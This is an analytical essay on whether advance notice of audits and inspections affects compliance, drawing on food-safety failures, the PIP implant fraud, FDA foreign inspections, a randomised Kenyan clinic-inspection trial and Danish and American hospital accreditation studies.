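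The FDA's specialists returned on 22 and 23 September to find out how the bacteria had spread. The farm had recently bought washing and drying equipment that had been used on other raw produce and was corroded and hard to clean. Workers also put melons into cold storage still warm from the field, so moisture condensed on the rind and helped Listeria grow (Rothschild, 2011). According to FreshPlaza, the farm could have reduced the risk by washing the fruit in chlorinated water, as FDA guidance recommended.

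These faults came from the machinery and the farm's normal way of working, and would have been there on any day of the packing season, so it matters little whether the farm knew the date of the July audit. The main failure was the content of the checklist. *Congressional Representatives Press FDA For Action on Third-Party Audits* (Carvajal, 2012) reports that congressional committee staff found the auditor had measured the farm against FDA regulations and ignored FDA guidance and industry best practice. The FDA had issued only guidance for cantaloupe processing, so a farm could score 96 while skipping the precautions that mattered most for its product.

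The owners had also bought the used equipment partly on the private auditor's advice, according to CIDRAP's *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012). This made it harder for the auditor to assess the equipment impartially. *Congress Slams Third-party Food Facility Audits* (Gaffney, 2012) reported that in January 2012 the FDA did not regulate private food auditors, which the committee's staff called "a significant gap in the food safety system".

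### Unannounced audits in food certification

The food industry later made some unannounced audits compulsory. The Global Food Safety Initiative, an industry body, sets minimum requirements for factory audit schemes but does no audits itself. Many large retailers insist on a certificate from a scheme the Initiative recognises. Since 2020, its requirements have included at least one unannounced audit every three years.

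Two of the largest schemes apply the rule in similar ways. Under BRCGS, which began as the British retail trade's standard, a factory can have one unannounced audit every three years or choose to have all its audits unannounced, which adds a plus sign to its grade. SQF, an American scheme, makes one of every three recertification audits unannounced, and the auditor arrives within a 60-day window around the anniversary of the first certification audit.

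This allows much less surprise than the word "unannounced" suggests. If an SQF factory does not know which of the three years will bring the unannounced audit, it faces three 60-day windows, so a surprise is possible on about 180 of 1,095 days, or 16%. In the other ten months of each year, there is no chance of a certification audit. A factory that can clean up in a week and relapse afterwards, as the former manager described at Blakely, could still do so in most years.

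There seems to be no sound public comparison of how factories score under these schemes with and without notice. Comparing BRCGS grades would mislead, because the factories that volunteer for unannounced audits every year are probably the ones most confident of passing. Certifiers could run a fairer test by choosing at random which factories get notice and then comparing the results.

### European device makers after the PIP fraud

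The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its approved file. In Europe, private organizations called notified bodies certify medical devices, and the manufacturer chooses and pays its own. PIP's was the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, when they visited the factory after an unusual number of implants had ruptured. By then, some 300,000 women around the world had received PIP implants.

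The Court of Justice of the European Union set out the history in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), a case brought by a German patient. TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to PIP between November 1998 and November 2008. It never examined the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that his staff hid evidence of the unapproved gel when the auditors were due.

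Advance notice helped PIP, but so did the audits' narrow scope. Staff can hide barrels in a morning, but years of purchases are harder to conceal. The patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP bought too little approved silicone for the number of implants it sold. In Ball and Knoepfle's terms, past misconduct had left evidence, so an auditor could still have found it in the accounts on an announced visit. The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to take the necessary steps only once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements.

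By then the European Commission had already asked for more. In September 2013 it recommended an unannounced audit at least once every three years, with two auditors on site for at least a day. They were to take a recently made device, preferably from the production line, and check it against the approved design. The Commission also asked notified bodies to compare the quantity of approved raw material a company had bought with the number of devices it had made, a check aimed at PIP's method. Manufacturers had to tell the notified body when they would not be producing, so they kept some influence over the timing.

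The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made unannounced audits a legal duty but reduced the minimum to one every five years. The notified body must also test samples during the visit and keep its audit plan secret. Between unannounced audits, it makes a surveillance visit about once a year, which it may announce. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a lighter regulation, under which notified bodies would make unannounced audits only when they had a specific reason. Such audits would still help to investigate a suspicion, but they would do little to deter a manufacturer that had not yet aroused any. PIP aroused no suspicion for most of the decade in which TÜV Rheinland visited it.

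The Commission changed how much notice factories get before an audit and what the audits cover at the same time. No published before-and-after study of device makers appears to measure compliance independently of the auditors.

### The FDA's inspections abroad

American food, drug and medical-device factories have long had to expect unannounced FDA inspections, while the FDA has given foreign factories up to 12 weeks' notice (Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025)). This is partly because inspectors travelling abroad need visas, transport and sometimes interpreters. Twelve weeks gives a plant time to clean, repair equipment and rewrite records.

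The FDA has tried surprise inspections in India twice, first from 2014 to 2015. The journalist Katherine Eban reported in *Bottle of Lies* (2019) that the share of Indian inspections with the agency's most serious finding rose by almost 60% during that first trial. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of inspections with and without notice, and it fits the expectation that surprise inspections find more serious problems. But it compares different inspections in different years, and the FDA was also becoming more suspicious of Indian drug makers, which would lead inspectors to look harder for fraud with or without notice.

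The second trial started in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023. By May 2024, inspectors had made 114 visits in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced, according to the certifier NSF (2025). These figures do not include what the inspectors found.

On 6 May 2025 the FDA said that it would extend unannounced inspections to more foreign factories. Its commissioner, Martin Makary, said that foreign companies had enjoyed a "double standard" (Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Announces Stricter Unannounced Inspections for Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025)). To support the change, the FDA claimed that it found deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, National Law Review reported. This comparison does not show the effect of advance notice, because foreign and American plants differ in many other ways. If notice were the only difference,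 the foreign plants should have looked better.

The FDA also has to make the threat of inspection credible with limited staff. It conducts about 3,000 foreign inspections a year in more than 90 countries. It fell behind after the pandemic, and RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, cites a count of more than 340 drug plants in India and China awaiting a visit in September 2024. If inspectors rarely come and the penalty is modest, a factory may ignore the threat even when visits are a complete surprise, as in the earlier worked example. Officials plan to shorten foreign visits so the same staff can make more of them, which would raise the chance of a visit but leave each inspector less time to read records.

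### What happened in American seafood plants

There are many anecdotes about factory audits but few statistical studies. The most useful study examines the FDA's inspections of American seafood plants. Inspectors applied two kinds of standard during the same visit, so researchers can compare how the threat of inspection affects compliance with each.

The older standard covers sanitation, such as clean surfaces, safe water and pest control. The newer one, in force since December 1997, requires plants to control hazards through a written plan, an approach called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Each plant identifies what could make its products dangerous and the steps at which it can prevent this, such as chilling fish before toxins form. It then sets limits for each step, monitors them, corrects failures and keeps records. Each plant is therefore held to its own plan, and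 the inspector has to judge whether the plan is good enough and whether staff follow it.

*Was It Something I Ate?* (Alberini, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2005) examined inspections from the first four years of the programme. Inspectors found at least one HACCP violation in 46% of visits and at least one sanitation violation in 64%. In about one visit in six, a plant's sanitation records did not match the conditions the inspector saw, so an audit based on records can be inaccurate.

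The researchers estimated each plant's inspection hazard, or how likely it was to be inspected at a given time, from its size, products, region, past results and the time since its last visit. The hazard rose with time since the last visit, as in Gandhi and colleagues' nine regimes. The median gap between visits was about 500 days. The researchers then used 5,299 repeat inspections to test whether plants had fewer violations when a visit was more likely. This indirectly shows compliance between audits, because an inspector who arrives when few plants expect a visit sees conditions closer to those on an ordinary day.

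| Type of violation | Effect of a higher inspection hazard | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| HACCP | −48.8 | 30.5 |
| Sanitation faults seen on site | −114.4 | 31.6 |
| Missing or inadequate monitoring records | −71.4 | 31.4 |
| Records that did not match conditions | −67.6 | 38.3 |

*Estimates from Alberini and colleagues. A negative number means fewer violations when a visit is more likely. As a rule of thumb, an estimate is statistically significant if it is at least twice its standard error.*

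The threat of an inspection clearly reduced visible sanitation faults, but only slightly. Inspectors found these faults in 43.5% of visits overall. The estimates imply that a typical plant was about 3 percentage points less likely to have such a fault 18 months after an inspection than 6 months after one.

The HACCP estimate also suggests fewer violations, but it is too uncertain to rule out no effect. This does not prove that plants ignored the threat, and the estimate's range of uncertainty overlaps with the one for sanitation. The effects could still plausibly differ, because staff who expect an inspector can scrub a floor the day before, whereas a sound hazard plan takes expertise, and inspectors sometimes misjudge it. HACCP was also new to both plants and inspectors.

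Another weakness of the comparison is that the hazards were not randomly assigned and depended partly on the plant's size and location. Alberini and colleagues controlled for both, but their method still relies on assumptions about how the chance of a visit changes over time.

Plants also tended to repeat their previous inspection results. A plant that had violated the HACCP rules at one inspection had a 54% predicted chance of a violation at the next, compared with 41% for a plant that had complied. The estimates imply a wider gap, roughly 20 percentage points, for visible sanitation faults. Compliant plants mostly stayed compliant without frequent visits, which is consistent with lasting compliance, but plants with violations often violated again even after an inspector had recorded their faults. Alberini and colleagues suggest that compliance costs some plants more than others. If so,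 inspection may have contributed little to the compliant plants' records.

Paperwork improved more steadily. Among plants that needed a HACCP plan, the share that had one rose from 65% in the first year to 84% in the first half of the fifth. Once written, a plan lasts, but following it takes work every day. Past compliance with HACCP did not make a plant any more likely to be clean at the next visit, contrary to what the FDA had expected.

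Weak follow-up may explain why so many violations persisted. The gap before the FDA's next inspection was about 10% longer after a HACCP violation, and 16% longer if the plant lacked a required HACCP plan. The researchers had expected the FDA to return sooner to plants that had done badly. It did return sooner to large plants and to plants that made smoked fish, one of the riskiest products.

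## Kenyan clinics: a new checklist, repeat visits and closures

Kenya's health ministry redesigned its clinic inspections so that the lower a clinic scored, the sooner the inspector would return, and a clinic that stayed at the bottom would have to close. The FDA, by contrast, tended to take longer to return to seafood plants that had broken its hazard rules. The ministry tried the new system in three counties and let researchers choose at random which areas got it. *Randomized Regulation* (Bedoya, Das and Dolinger, 2022) reports the results. Of the randomised trials, this one comes closest to testing the full combination of checklist, repeat visits and penalties.

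### The old inspections and the new

Under the old system, separate national boards regulated doctors, nurses, laboratories, pharmacies and so on, and each sent its own inspectors. They visited only private facilities, usually to fill a quota or after a complaint or a serious accident. About 4% of facilities had a visit each year. Tama, Khayoni and colleagues (2021) interviewed 77 officials, inspectors and clinic staff about the change for *What Lies Behind Successful Regulation?* Staff remembered the old visits as "police raids", and everyone interviewed acknowledged that inspectors had commonly taken bribes.

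In March 2016 the ministry replaced the boards' separate criteria with one public checklist of 471 items for both public and private facilities. Small clinics skip the sections on services they don't offer, such as surgery. Most items have a yes-or-no answer, but a few leave room for judgement. Under Kenya Gazette's *The Public Health (Checklist Forms) Rules, 2016* (2016), for instance, inspectors rate a clinic's general cleanliness on a four-step scale from "very dissatisfactory" to "very satisfactory".

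Inspectors entered their answers on a tablet, which calculated the score as a percentage of the maximum. The boards wanted a scoring system that clinics could easily understand, so they did not weight items by cost or importance. A clinic could earn as many points for pinning a written procedure to the wall as for buying an expensive waste-disposal system.

| Score | Category | Facilities in 2015 | What follows |
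|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less, or no valid licence | Non-compliant | See below | Immediate closure |
| 11–40% | Minimally compliant | 66% | Re-inspection after 3 months; closure if still in this band at the third inspection |
| 41–60% | Partially compliant | 31% | Re-inspection after 6 months; closure if still in this band at the third inspection |
| 61–75% | Substantially compliant | 3% | Re-inspection after 12 months |
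| Over 75% | Fully compliant | Under 1% | Re-inspection after 24 months |

Hardly any facility scored 10% or less, but 53% of private facilities had no valid licence, so applying the rules strictly would have closed more than half the private sector. The standards were also very demanding for everyone else. The boards kept the thresholds even though pilot visits had shown that almost all facilities would score in the 11–40% band.

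The ministry chose the 12 best candidates from a training course with field tests as its inspectors, but because of absences, only about six worked full time on average. No inspector could visit the same facility twice in a row, so familiarity was less likely to inflate scores than in Florida's restaurants. World Bank staff also rechecked scores at randomly chosen facilities.

### How much of a surprise the visits were

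Bedoya and colleagues describe the inspections in detail but do not say whether clinics knew the dates. Exemplars in Global Health's *Kenya shows how clear regulations and regular inspections improve quality*, an article based partly on interviews with the researchers, calls them "unannounced". But the 2016 rules allow inspectors to send a facility the checklist at least two weeks before a visit, for staff to fill in and return. A clinic that received it this way would have had a fair idea of what to expect. All facilities in the trial received the checklist before the first inspection.

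The later visits were predictable, even if nobody announced the dates. A clinic that scored 35% knew from the published rules that the inspector would be back in about three months. In practice, strikes, staff absences and vehicle breakdowns made the timing less regular. Inspectors took seven and a half months to complete 90% of first visits, instead of the planned four, and Tama and colleagues report that fewer than two-thirds of facilities had a second routine inspection during the pilot year. The trial is therefore good evidence about frequent inspections, but only weak evidence about surprise ones.

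### The trial and its main result

The researchers randomly assigned whole local markets rather than individual clinics, because closing one clinic affects its neighbours, which gain patients and perhaps a reason to improve. They sorted all 1,348 facilities in the three counties into 273 markets, each covering an area within 4 km of a central point. In 90 markets, inspectors applied the new rules. In another 96, they also posted a letter grade from A to D at each facility. The remaining 87 markets were the control group, which stayed under the old system and in practice received hardly any inspections.

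Inspections ran from November 2016 to December 2017. Between March and August 2018, three to eight months after the inspections ended, the researchers' own staff visited 1,285 facilities and scored them on the same checklist. These survey scores are more trustworthy than the inspectors' because a lenient or bribed inspector could not affect them. However, clinic staff could see the surveyors and could have tidied up for them, although they had less to gain than when an inspector came.

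Facilities in the control group scored 35.5% on average, about the same as in 2015. Those in inspected markets scored 5.2 points higher, a gain of 0.49 standard deviations. Private facilities gained 6.3 points and public ones 2.8. The average patient saw a smaller improvement of 3.9 points because the busiest facilities improved less.

Half a standard deviation is a large effect for a programme that gave clinics no money or equipment, but most clinics remained far from the standard. According to the World Bank's *A Global Model for Improved Patient Safety*, 51% of inspected facilities were still in the 11–40% band after the trial, compared with 70% of control facilities. The rules eventually required facilities in that band to close.

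Publishing the grades added no measurable improvement. Facilities gained 5.4 points where inspectors kept the results private and 4.9 where they posted them, a difference well within chance. In Los Angeles, by contrast, restaurant hygiene appeared to improve after the county introduced grade cards. Inspectors posted the Kenyan grades in waiting rooms and other prominent places, and project staff handed out 65,000 explanatory flyers, but the share of patients who noticed a scorecard was only 8 percentage points higher than in the control group. Patients may also have known already roughly which clinics were good. Before the trial, higher-scoring private clinics charged more, and higher-scoring public clinics drew more patients.

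### Sinks, supplies and hand washing

The checklist covers both durable and reversible compliance, so it matters which items improved.

| Type of item | Control facilities complying | Gain in inspected markets |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-cost supplies, such as drip stands | 36% | 8.6 points |
| Equipment, such as delivery beds | 28% | 7.2 points |
| Infrastructure, such as water and ventilation | 41% | 6.3 points |
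| Low-cost supplies, such as disinfectant and thermometers | 38% | 6.2 points |
| Medical records | 47% | 4.9 points |
| Written procedures | 8% | 3.5 points |
| Management, such as staff lists and service contracts | 29% | 3.4 points |

*Figures from Bedoya and colleagues, measured after inspections ended.*

The largest gains were in durable items. Low-cost supplies also improved, which may mean that some clinics kept restocking after the inspectors left. But this category combines consumables, such as disinfectant and gloves, with durable items such as thermometers, and the published results do not separate them.

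Bedoya and colleagues argue that the pattern rules out a merely cosmetic response, because clinics did relatively little about written procedures, which they could simply print. But written procedures improved most relative to their starting point, by 45%. A better argument is that clinics improved more on medium-cost and high-cost items than on low-cost ones, even though meeting every item in the lowest cost category would have added 34 points, enough to lift the average facility well above 60% and out of danger of closure.

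Hand washing is the clearest case of reversible compliance. Before the trial, the researchers' observers sat in on consultations and recorded 41,118 occasions when staff should have cleaned their hands. Staff did so about 2% of the time. Ignorance and lack of supplies explain only part of this. In a presentation of the baseline results, Bedoya reported that, for hand hygiene before an injection or a blood draw, knowledge of the rule was 68%, access to supplies was 70% and practice was 2%.

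Inspectors using the checklist look for a sink with running water and for soap at the hand-washing area. Each is worth 2 points out of 100 in the consulting-room section. No hand-washing item covers whether staff wash their hands, so a clinic could earn full marks with a hand-washing rate of 2%.

After the trial, observers watched 19,178 consultations and other contacts with patients. Bedoya and colleagues found no statistically significant change in infection-control practice after adjusting for the number of outcomes they tested. Most of the estimates were small and positive. In the main text, they report infection control as a whole, without a separate result for hand hygiene.

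Inspections thus changed what clinics owned but had little detectable effect on how staff cared for patients. This fits the distinction between durable and reversible compliance but does not test it cleanly, because inspectors never scored hand washing. Clinics had no regulatory reason to improve it, and we cannot tell from the trial whether they would have kept up a habit that did count towards the score.

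Scoring the habit would also be difficult. Bedoya and colleagues cite Leonard and Masatu's finding that health workers' performance improves as soon as somebody watches them and fades just as quickly. An inspector who scored hand hygiene would mainly measure audit-day compliance. The 2% figure may also overstate the clinics' usual compliance, because staff knew that an observer was in the room.

The researchers found no sign that clinics neglected what the inspector did not score, which is the danger Lazear saw in announcing examination questions in advance. Staffing, pay and patients' reports of their care did not count towards the checklist score, and none of them declined significantly. Consultations in public clinics may have become slightly longer.

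### Whether the gains lasted

Bedoya and colleagues surveyed facilities an average of seven months after the last inspection or closure visit, and as long as 18 months after for some, so they could check whether the effect faded. Scores were 7 points above the control group where the last inspection was about 10 months earlier, and 4 points above where it was about 7 months earlier. If the effect had faded, the gap should have been smaller after the longer wait.

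But the markets with the longest gap after the last visit had also entered the programme earlier and had more inspections, about 2.4 per facility compared with 1.6 to 2.0 elsewhere. The extra visits may have raised scores in these markets enough to hide some later decline. The comparison shows that clinics did not quickly undo their improvements, which is unsurprising because much of the gain consists of equipment and building work.

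The survey may also have reached clinics while they still expected inspections. A facility that had scored 50% in late 2017 would have expected another visit in the middle of 2018, when the surveyors came. To measure compliance without that threat, the researchers would have had to return after clinics realised that inspections had stopped. They could not keep an uninspected control group for long, because the cabinet's approval covered only one year.

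### Closures that did not hold

The government closed 24% of the private facilities in inspected markets at some point. Most of the closed facilities were unlicensed. It closed 45% of unlicensed facilities and 7% of licensed ones, although the rules required it to close every unlicensed one.

The ministry had planned for county public health officers to shut a facility within a day or two of an inspector's report, but the average delay was 70 days. Officers complained that the work was not part of their job and that they had no money for transport, but Tama and colleagues also heard about conflicts of interest. Some county officers owned clinics themselves. Others lived in the same village as a clinic's owner and feared reprisals once the national officials had gone back to Nairobi. Field staff said clinics had told them that one officer collected a monthly payment.

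The ministry eventually sent its own coordinator from Nairobi to carry out closures, which caused delays of up to six months. It had also given clinics with expired licences 90 days' grace if their staff were qualified and intended to renew. Long strikes by public doctors and nurses made officials even more reluctant to close private clinics, because these were often the only ones open. The 385 closure visits led to the physical closure of 176 facilities, along with many departments such as laboratories. One inspector recalled a clinic that kept operating as normal with the closure notice on its door.

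By the time of the survey, 24% of initially unlicensed clinics in control markets were no longer operating, and the share was 8.9 percentage points higher in inspected markets. This effect is much smaller than the number of closures because many clinics reopened, usually without a licence, and some would have failed anyway. New unlicensed clinics also replaced old ones, and unlicensed clinics as a group ended up seeing about as many patients in inspected markets as in control markets.

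Patients lost little from this weak enforcement, since the clinics that shut were mostly tiny. Bedoya and colleagues calculate that 87% of the improvement for the average patient came from facilities that stayed open and got better, and only 5% from bad ones closing. Inspections also led some owners to get licensed. The share of private facilities with a licence was 7.7 percentage points higher than the control group's 50%, though this difference falls just short of statistical significance.

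### Which part of the package worked

Control clinics also received the checklist, and their scores did not change. Handing out a detailed list of requirements without follow-up visits therefore seems to have had no effect. The checklist may still have made the inspections more effective, but the trial had no group of clinics with frequent inspections and no checklist for comparison.

The trial always combined visits with penalties, so their separate effects are unknown. There are some reasons to doubt that fear of closure caused most of the improvement. Only 6% of facilities in inspected markets went through all three inspections, so the government had few chances to close a clinic for failing to improve, and most closures were over licences. Officials thought it inappropriate to close public clinics, however badly they performed, but those clinics improved too. Scores also did not cluster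 just above 40%, as they would have if many clinics had improved only enough to escape the lowest common band.

Bedoya and colleagues also found that private clinics with the lowest predicted chance of closure gained the most, 7.6 points compared with 5.5 for those with the highest, but these estimates are too imprecise to show that the gains differed. The researchers suggest that good clinics improved to stay ahead of competitors that were catching up, though they say they did not design the trial to test this explanation.

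Clinics may also have overestimated the risk of being sanctioned. The system was new, nearly all of them had scores that exposed them to some sanction, and they had not yet seen how rarely the government imposed sanctions. If that is why they improved, the effect could shrink as they learn the actual risk.

Or the visits may have helped because inspectors explained what was wrong. Clinic staff told Tama and colleagues that the new inspectors were friendly, answered questions patiently and treated the visit as a joint effort. Staff watched the inspector fill in the checklist and received a summary at the end. Nearly everyone considered the process fair, and some clinics asked for a re-inspection after making improvements, which they probably would not have done under the old system. Bedoya and colleagues mention earlier research in which in-person feedback still improved clinical work 18 months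 later, provided that health workers received it over several visits.

The interviews probably make the inspections sound somewhat better than they were. Tama and colleagues acknowledge that two members of the research team had played substantial roles in running the inspections, and respondents may have wanted to seem cooperative. Still, managers of public clinics resented low scores for shortages they had no budget to fix, and small private clinics wanted more time to raise money. There were still a few reports of inspectors soliciting bribes, but only 2% of managers' comments about inspections in the researchers' own survey concerned corruption.

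### Inspection compared with mentoring

Many health programmes in poorer countries try to improve clinics through advice and training instead of sanctions. One of them, SafeCare, mentors clinics as they work towards certification in steps. Bedoya and colleagues compare their results with two randomised trials of SafeCare. In Tanzania, King and colleagues (2021) found that private clinics in the programme scored 4.4 points, or 8.5%, higher than those outside it. The closest Kenyan equivalent, licensed private and non-profit facilities, gained 8.8 points, or 23%. In Nigeria, Dunsch and colleagues (2022) found no effect on public clinics one year after the programme.

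This comparison is between countries with different clinics and measures, so it can't show that sanctions work better than support. The Kenyan figure also covers only clinics that were still open at the end of the trial, so it would be too high if the weakest ones closed. The comparison does show that an improvement of this size doesn't always require expensive support.

The difference in cost is much clearer. The Tanzanian programme cost more than $8,000 per facility. In the Kenyan pilot, a visit cost $165 and each facility received about three, for a total of $495. The researchers expect this to fall to $285 in a national programme with more local offices. Chege, Wafula and colleagues (2022) independently arrived at $309 in *An analysis of the economic costs of Kenya’s Joint Health Inspection innovations*. Bedoya and colleagues say that SafeCare cost 26 to 28 times as much, but that ratio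 uses the projected costs, and with the pilot's actual cost it is about 16. The pilot figure covers inspection and enforcement visits, not what clinics spent on beds and building work.

Nobody knows whether the inspections made patients healthier. Kenya has no system for counting infections that patients catch in clinics, and nearly half of deaths went unregistered in 2021. Deaths caused by a single outpatient visit are so rare that Bedoya and colleagues estimate a trial would need more than a billion patients in each group to detect a worthwhile reduction. They instead used the higher prices that better-scoring private clinics charged before the trial to estimate what the improvement was worth to patients. They put the benefit at $2.4 million a year, about ten times the projected running cost. The calculation assumes that patients pay more because of the things on the checklist, although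 it allows for differences in patients' wealth, education and health.

The Kenyan government has since planned to extend the inspections to the rest of the country. Tama and colleagues doubt it could control bribery as effectively without the World Bank staff who rechecked scores during the pilot and made sure closed clinics stayed shut.

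## Danish and American hospitals: accreditation visits with and without notice

The Kenyan trial provided only weak evidence about the effect of surprise visits. A trial in Danish hospitals kept the checklist and the consequences the same and varied only whether hospitals were told of the visit in advance. Surveyors recorded about as many faults with notice as without. In American hospitals, however, slightly fewer patients die during surveyors' visits than at other times, which suggests that staff behave differently when surveyors are present.

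### The complaint about announced surveys

An accreditation body certifies that a hospital meets a written set of standards. Its auditors are called surveyors, and their visits are called surveys. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports that more than 70 countries have accreditation programmes and that most programmes tell hospitals the survey date 6 to 12 months ahead. Critics complain that hospitals use the time to "put on a show". *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* (Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues, 2026) lists tactics managers use, such as putting their most compliant staff on duty, planning the timetable around weak areas and cultivating good relations with the surveyors.

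*Increasing the options for reducing adverse events* reports that the health department of the Australian state of Victoria defended advance notice, arguing that a fixed date lets hospitals check and improve their systems before the survey. This argument treats preparation as the main benefit of a survey, which is more plausible for compliance that lasts once achieved than for compliance that can be reversed.

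Preparation is also expensive. The University of York's *Questions over external NHS inspections* estimates that one inspection by the national regulator costs an English hospital between £169,000 and £420,000, depending on the hospital's size and how much it prepares. In Denmark, doctors objected that preparing for surveys took time away from patients.

### The Danish trial

The Danish accreditation institute, IKAS, began accrediting all the country's hospitals in 2010. It surveyed each hospital every three years, visited again about halfway between surveys, and always announced the date in advance. IKAS didn't fine hospitals for bad results, but it published the results online. After the doctors complained, the IKAS board paid for a trial to help decide whether to stop giving notice.

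Twenty-three of Denmark's 30 public hospitals took part. The researchers gave each one a date for the management meeting that normally follows a survey, so all 23 expected the surveyors on the two days before it. They did not tell any hospital to expect a surprise visit, because it might then have prepared early. The surveyors visited 11 randomly chosen hospitals on the expected days and the other 12 about three months earlier.

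Nine surveyors worked in pairs of one doctor and one nurse. They used 113 of the programme's 473 indicators, 102 of which concerned whether staff followed the hospital's guidelines in practice, according to the trial's protocol, *Unannounced or announced periodic hospital surveys* (2015). The surveyors scored the indicators separately for each ward they visited, which produced 16,202 scores, or about 704 per hospital. The researchers counted only the highest mark as compliant.

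| | Unannounced | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 12 | 11 |
| Scores | 8,519 | 7,683 |
| Compliant | 96.0% | 96.5% |
| Not fully compliant | 4.0% | 3.5% |

*Results from Ehlers and colleagues, before adjustment.*

After adjusting for differences between indicators, Ehlers and colleagues found that compliance was 0.6 percentage points lower in the unannounced group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.51 points lower to 1.31 points higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The paper's abstract describes the −0.6 as a difference in non-compliance, which would reverse its direction, but the results table shows that it refers to compliance. They also analyzed eight standards critical for patient safety separately. Every hospital complied fully with two of them, including the treatment of cardiac arrest, and the other six showed no significant difference between the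 groups.

Denmark kept its announced surveys, according to *Short-Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods* (Hinchcliff, Glennie and colleagues, 2017), a review for the Australian government's health safety commission.

### How much the trial could detect

The researchers designed the trial to detect a doubling of non-compliance, from 5% with notice to 10% without. They assumed that scores from the same hospital would be only slightly more alike than scores from different hospitals, with a correlation of 0.01, but the actual correlation was 0.11. The more alike a hospital's scores are, the less information each additional score adds. By the usual formula, each hospital's 704 scores contained about as much information as 9 independent ones, instead of the 88 the researchers had planned for. The trial's chance of detecting the doubling would therefore have been roughly 30%, not the intended 98%.

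Even so, the published interval extends to only 2.5 points more non-compliance in the unannounced group, which excludes a five-point difference. But the interval looks too narrow. With a correlation of 0.11, the same formula would give a margin of about five points either way. Ehlers and colleagues calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the 23 hospitals, and their model produced an estimate for only 78 of the 100 resamples. The trial is therefore evidence against a large effect, but perhaps weaker evidence than the interval suggests.

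The Danish trial could not have ruled out an effect as large as the one seen in Las Vegas, where restaurants received 21% more demerits when the inspector surprised them. The Danish estimate of 0.6 percentage points, on a base of 3.5%, amounts to about 17% more faults, though it could be due to chance and the two measures differ. Because compliance was already about 96%, even a sizeable relative increase in faults would have changed the overall score very little.

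High compliance may also mean the hospitals had little to hide. Hinchcliff and colleagues describe a study by Fiene (1996) that compared announced and unannounced inspections of American childcare centres. Good centres did equally well in both, while centres that had done badly with notice did even worse without it. If hospitals behave similarly, unannounced inspections would matter most for a few weak ones, and an average across 23 mostly good hospitals would obscure the effect.

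The hospitals that knew the date also had little reason to prepare, because IKAS had agreed to keep the results private and not to let them affect accreditation. According to the protocol, which predates the results, both groups might therefore behave alike, because managers either wanted to try out an unannounced survey at little political risk or doubted the announced date. Ehlers and colleagues heard rumours that hospitals had decided to do nothing, but could not confirm them in any of Denmark's five regions.

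The 12 hospitals in the unannounced group knew that surveyors were coming within months, and some may already have started to prepare. This would also have made the two groups more alike.

In the trial, therefore, notice made little difference to what surveyors found when hospitals were already doing well and had almost nothing at stake. The trial was not designed to test whether unannounced surveys improve later compliance. Surveyors visited each hospital once, and a hospital that expected surprise visits for years might behave differently from one that had a single early visit.

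### Two days' notice in Australia

An earlier Australian pilot found more of a difference, but its design was weaker. *An empirical test of short notice surveys in two accreditation programmes* (Greenfield, Moldovan and colleagues, 2012) covers 20 healthcare organizations and 7 general practices that volunteered for a survey at two days' notice. The normal notice was four months for the organizations and a year for the practices. Surveyors used about a third of the usual criteria, and the researchers compared the ratings with those from each participant's last announced survey.

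The ratings were similar overall, but more participants fell below the accreditation threshold in the short-notice surveys. Their ratings were worse mainly on clinical standards and changed less on administration. We would expect this if notice mainly helps with reversible compliance, such as checking each patient's identity.

There are other possible explanations. The participants were not randomly assigned, and clinical care could have worsened between the two surveys. The surveyors, whom the agencies chose and trained specially for the pilot, may also have looked harder for clinical faults. Hinchcliff, who worked on the pilot, and colleagues say that it was too small for reliable conclusions. The larger, randomised Danish trial also used indicators that mostly concerned everyday practice, and it found no clear difference.

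### Deaths during American survey weeks

The Joint Commission, the best-known American accreditation body, switched to unannounced surveys in 2006. It wanted hospitals to provide good care at all times instead of preparing for a known survey date. Ehlers and colleagues note that studies of trends in hospital performance have not clearly shown whether the change worked.

The surveys last about a week and take place every 18 to 36 months. After a survey, a hospital can expect about a year and a half without another routine one, but after that the exact week is hard to guess. The stakes are much higher than in the Danish trial because losing accreditation can damage a hospital's reputation or even lead to its closure.

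In *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) used the uncertain timing of surveys to study what happens when surveyors arrive. They compared 244,787 admissions during survey weeks with 1,462,339 in the three weeks before and after. The patients were covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, and were admitted to 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012.

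| Deaths within 30 days of admission | Surrounding weeks | Survey week | Adjusted difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 7.21% | 7.03% | −0.12 (−0.22 to −0.01) |
| Major teaching hospitals | 6.41% | 5.93% | −0.38 (−0.74 to −0.03) |

The adjusted difference for all hospitals was about one death per 830 admissions. If it is real, around 290 fewer patients in the sample died than would have without the surveyors' visits. The difference was larger in major teaching hospitals, about one death per 260 admissions.

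Both intervals come close to zero, so chance could explain the results. Barnett and colleagues tested this by shuffling the survey dates 1,000 times and repeating the comparison. The actual fall in deaths was larger than 99.5% of the falls found with false dates. Hospitals also did not seem to have avoided difficult cases while surveyors were there, since the number of admissions, the patients' characteristics and the procedures they received were similar across the weeks.

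The fall in deaths is harder to explain. *Clostridium difficile* infections, deaths from cardiac arrest in hospital and two standard measures of patient safety did not change significantly. If staff had simply washed their hands more often, we might expect fewer infections. But these events are probably less common than deaths overall, so the study could have missed a small improvement.

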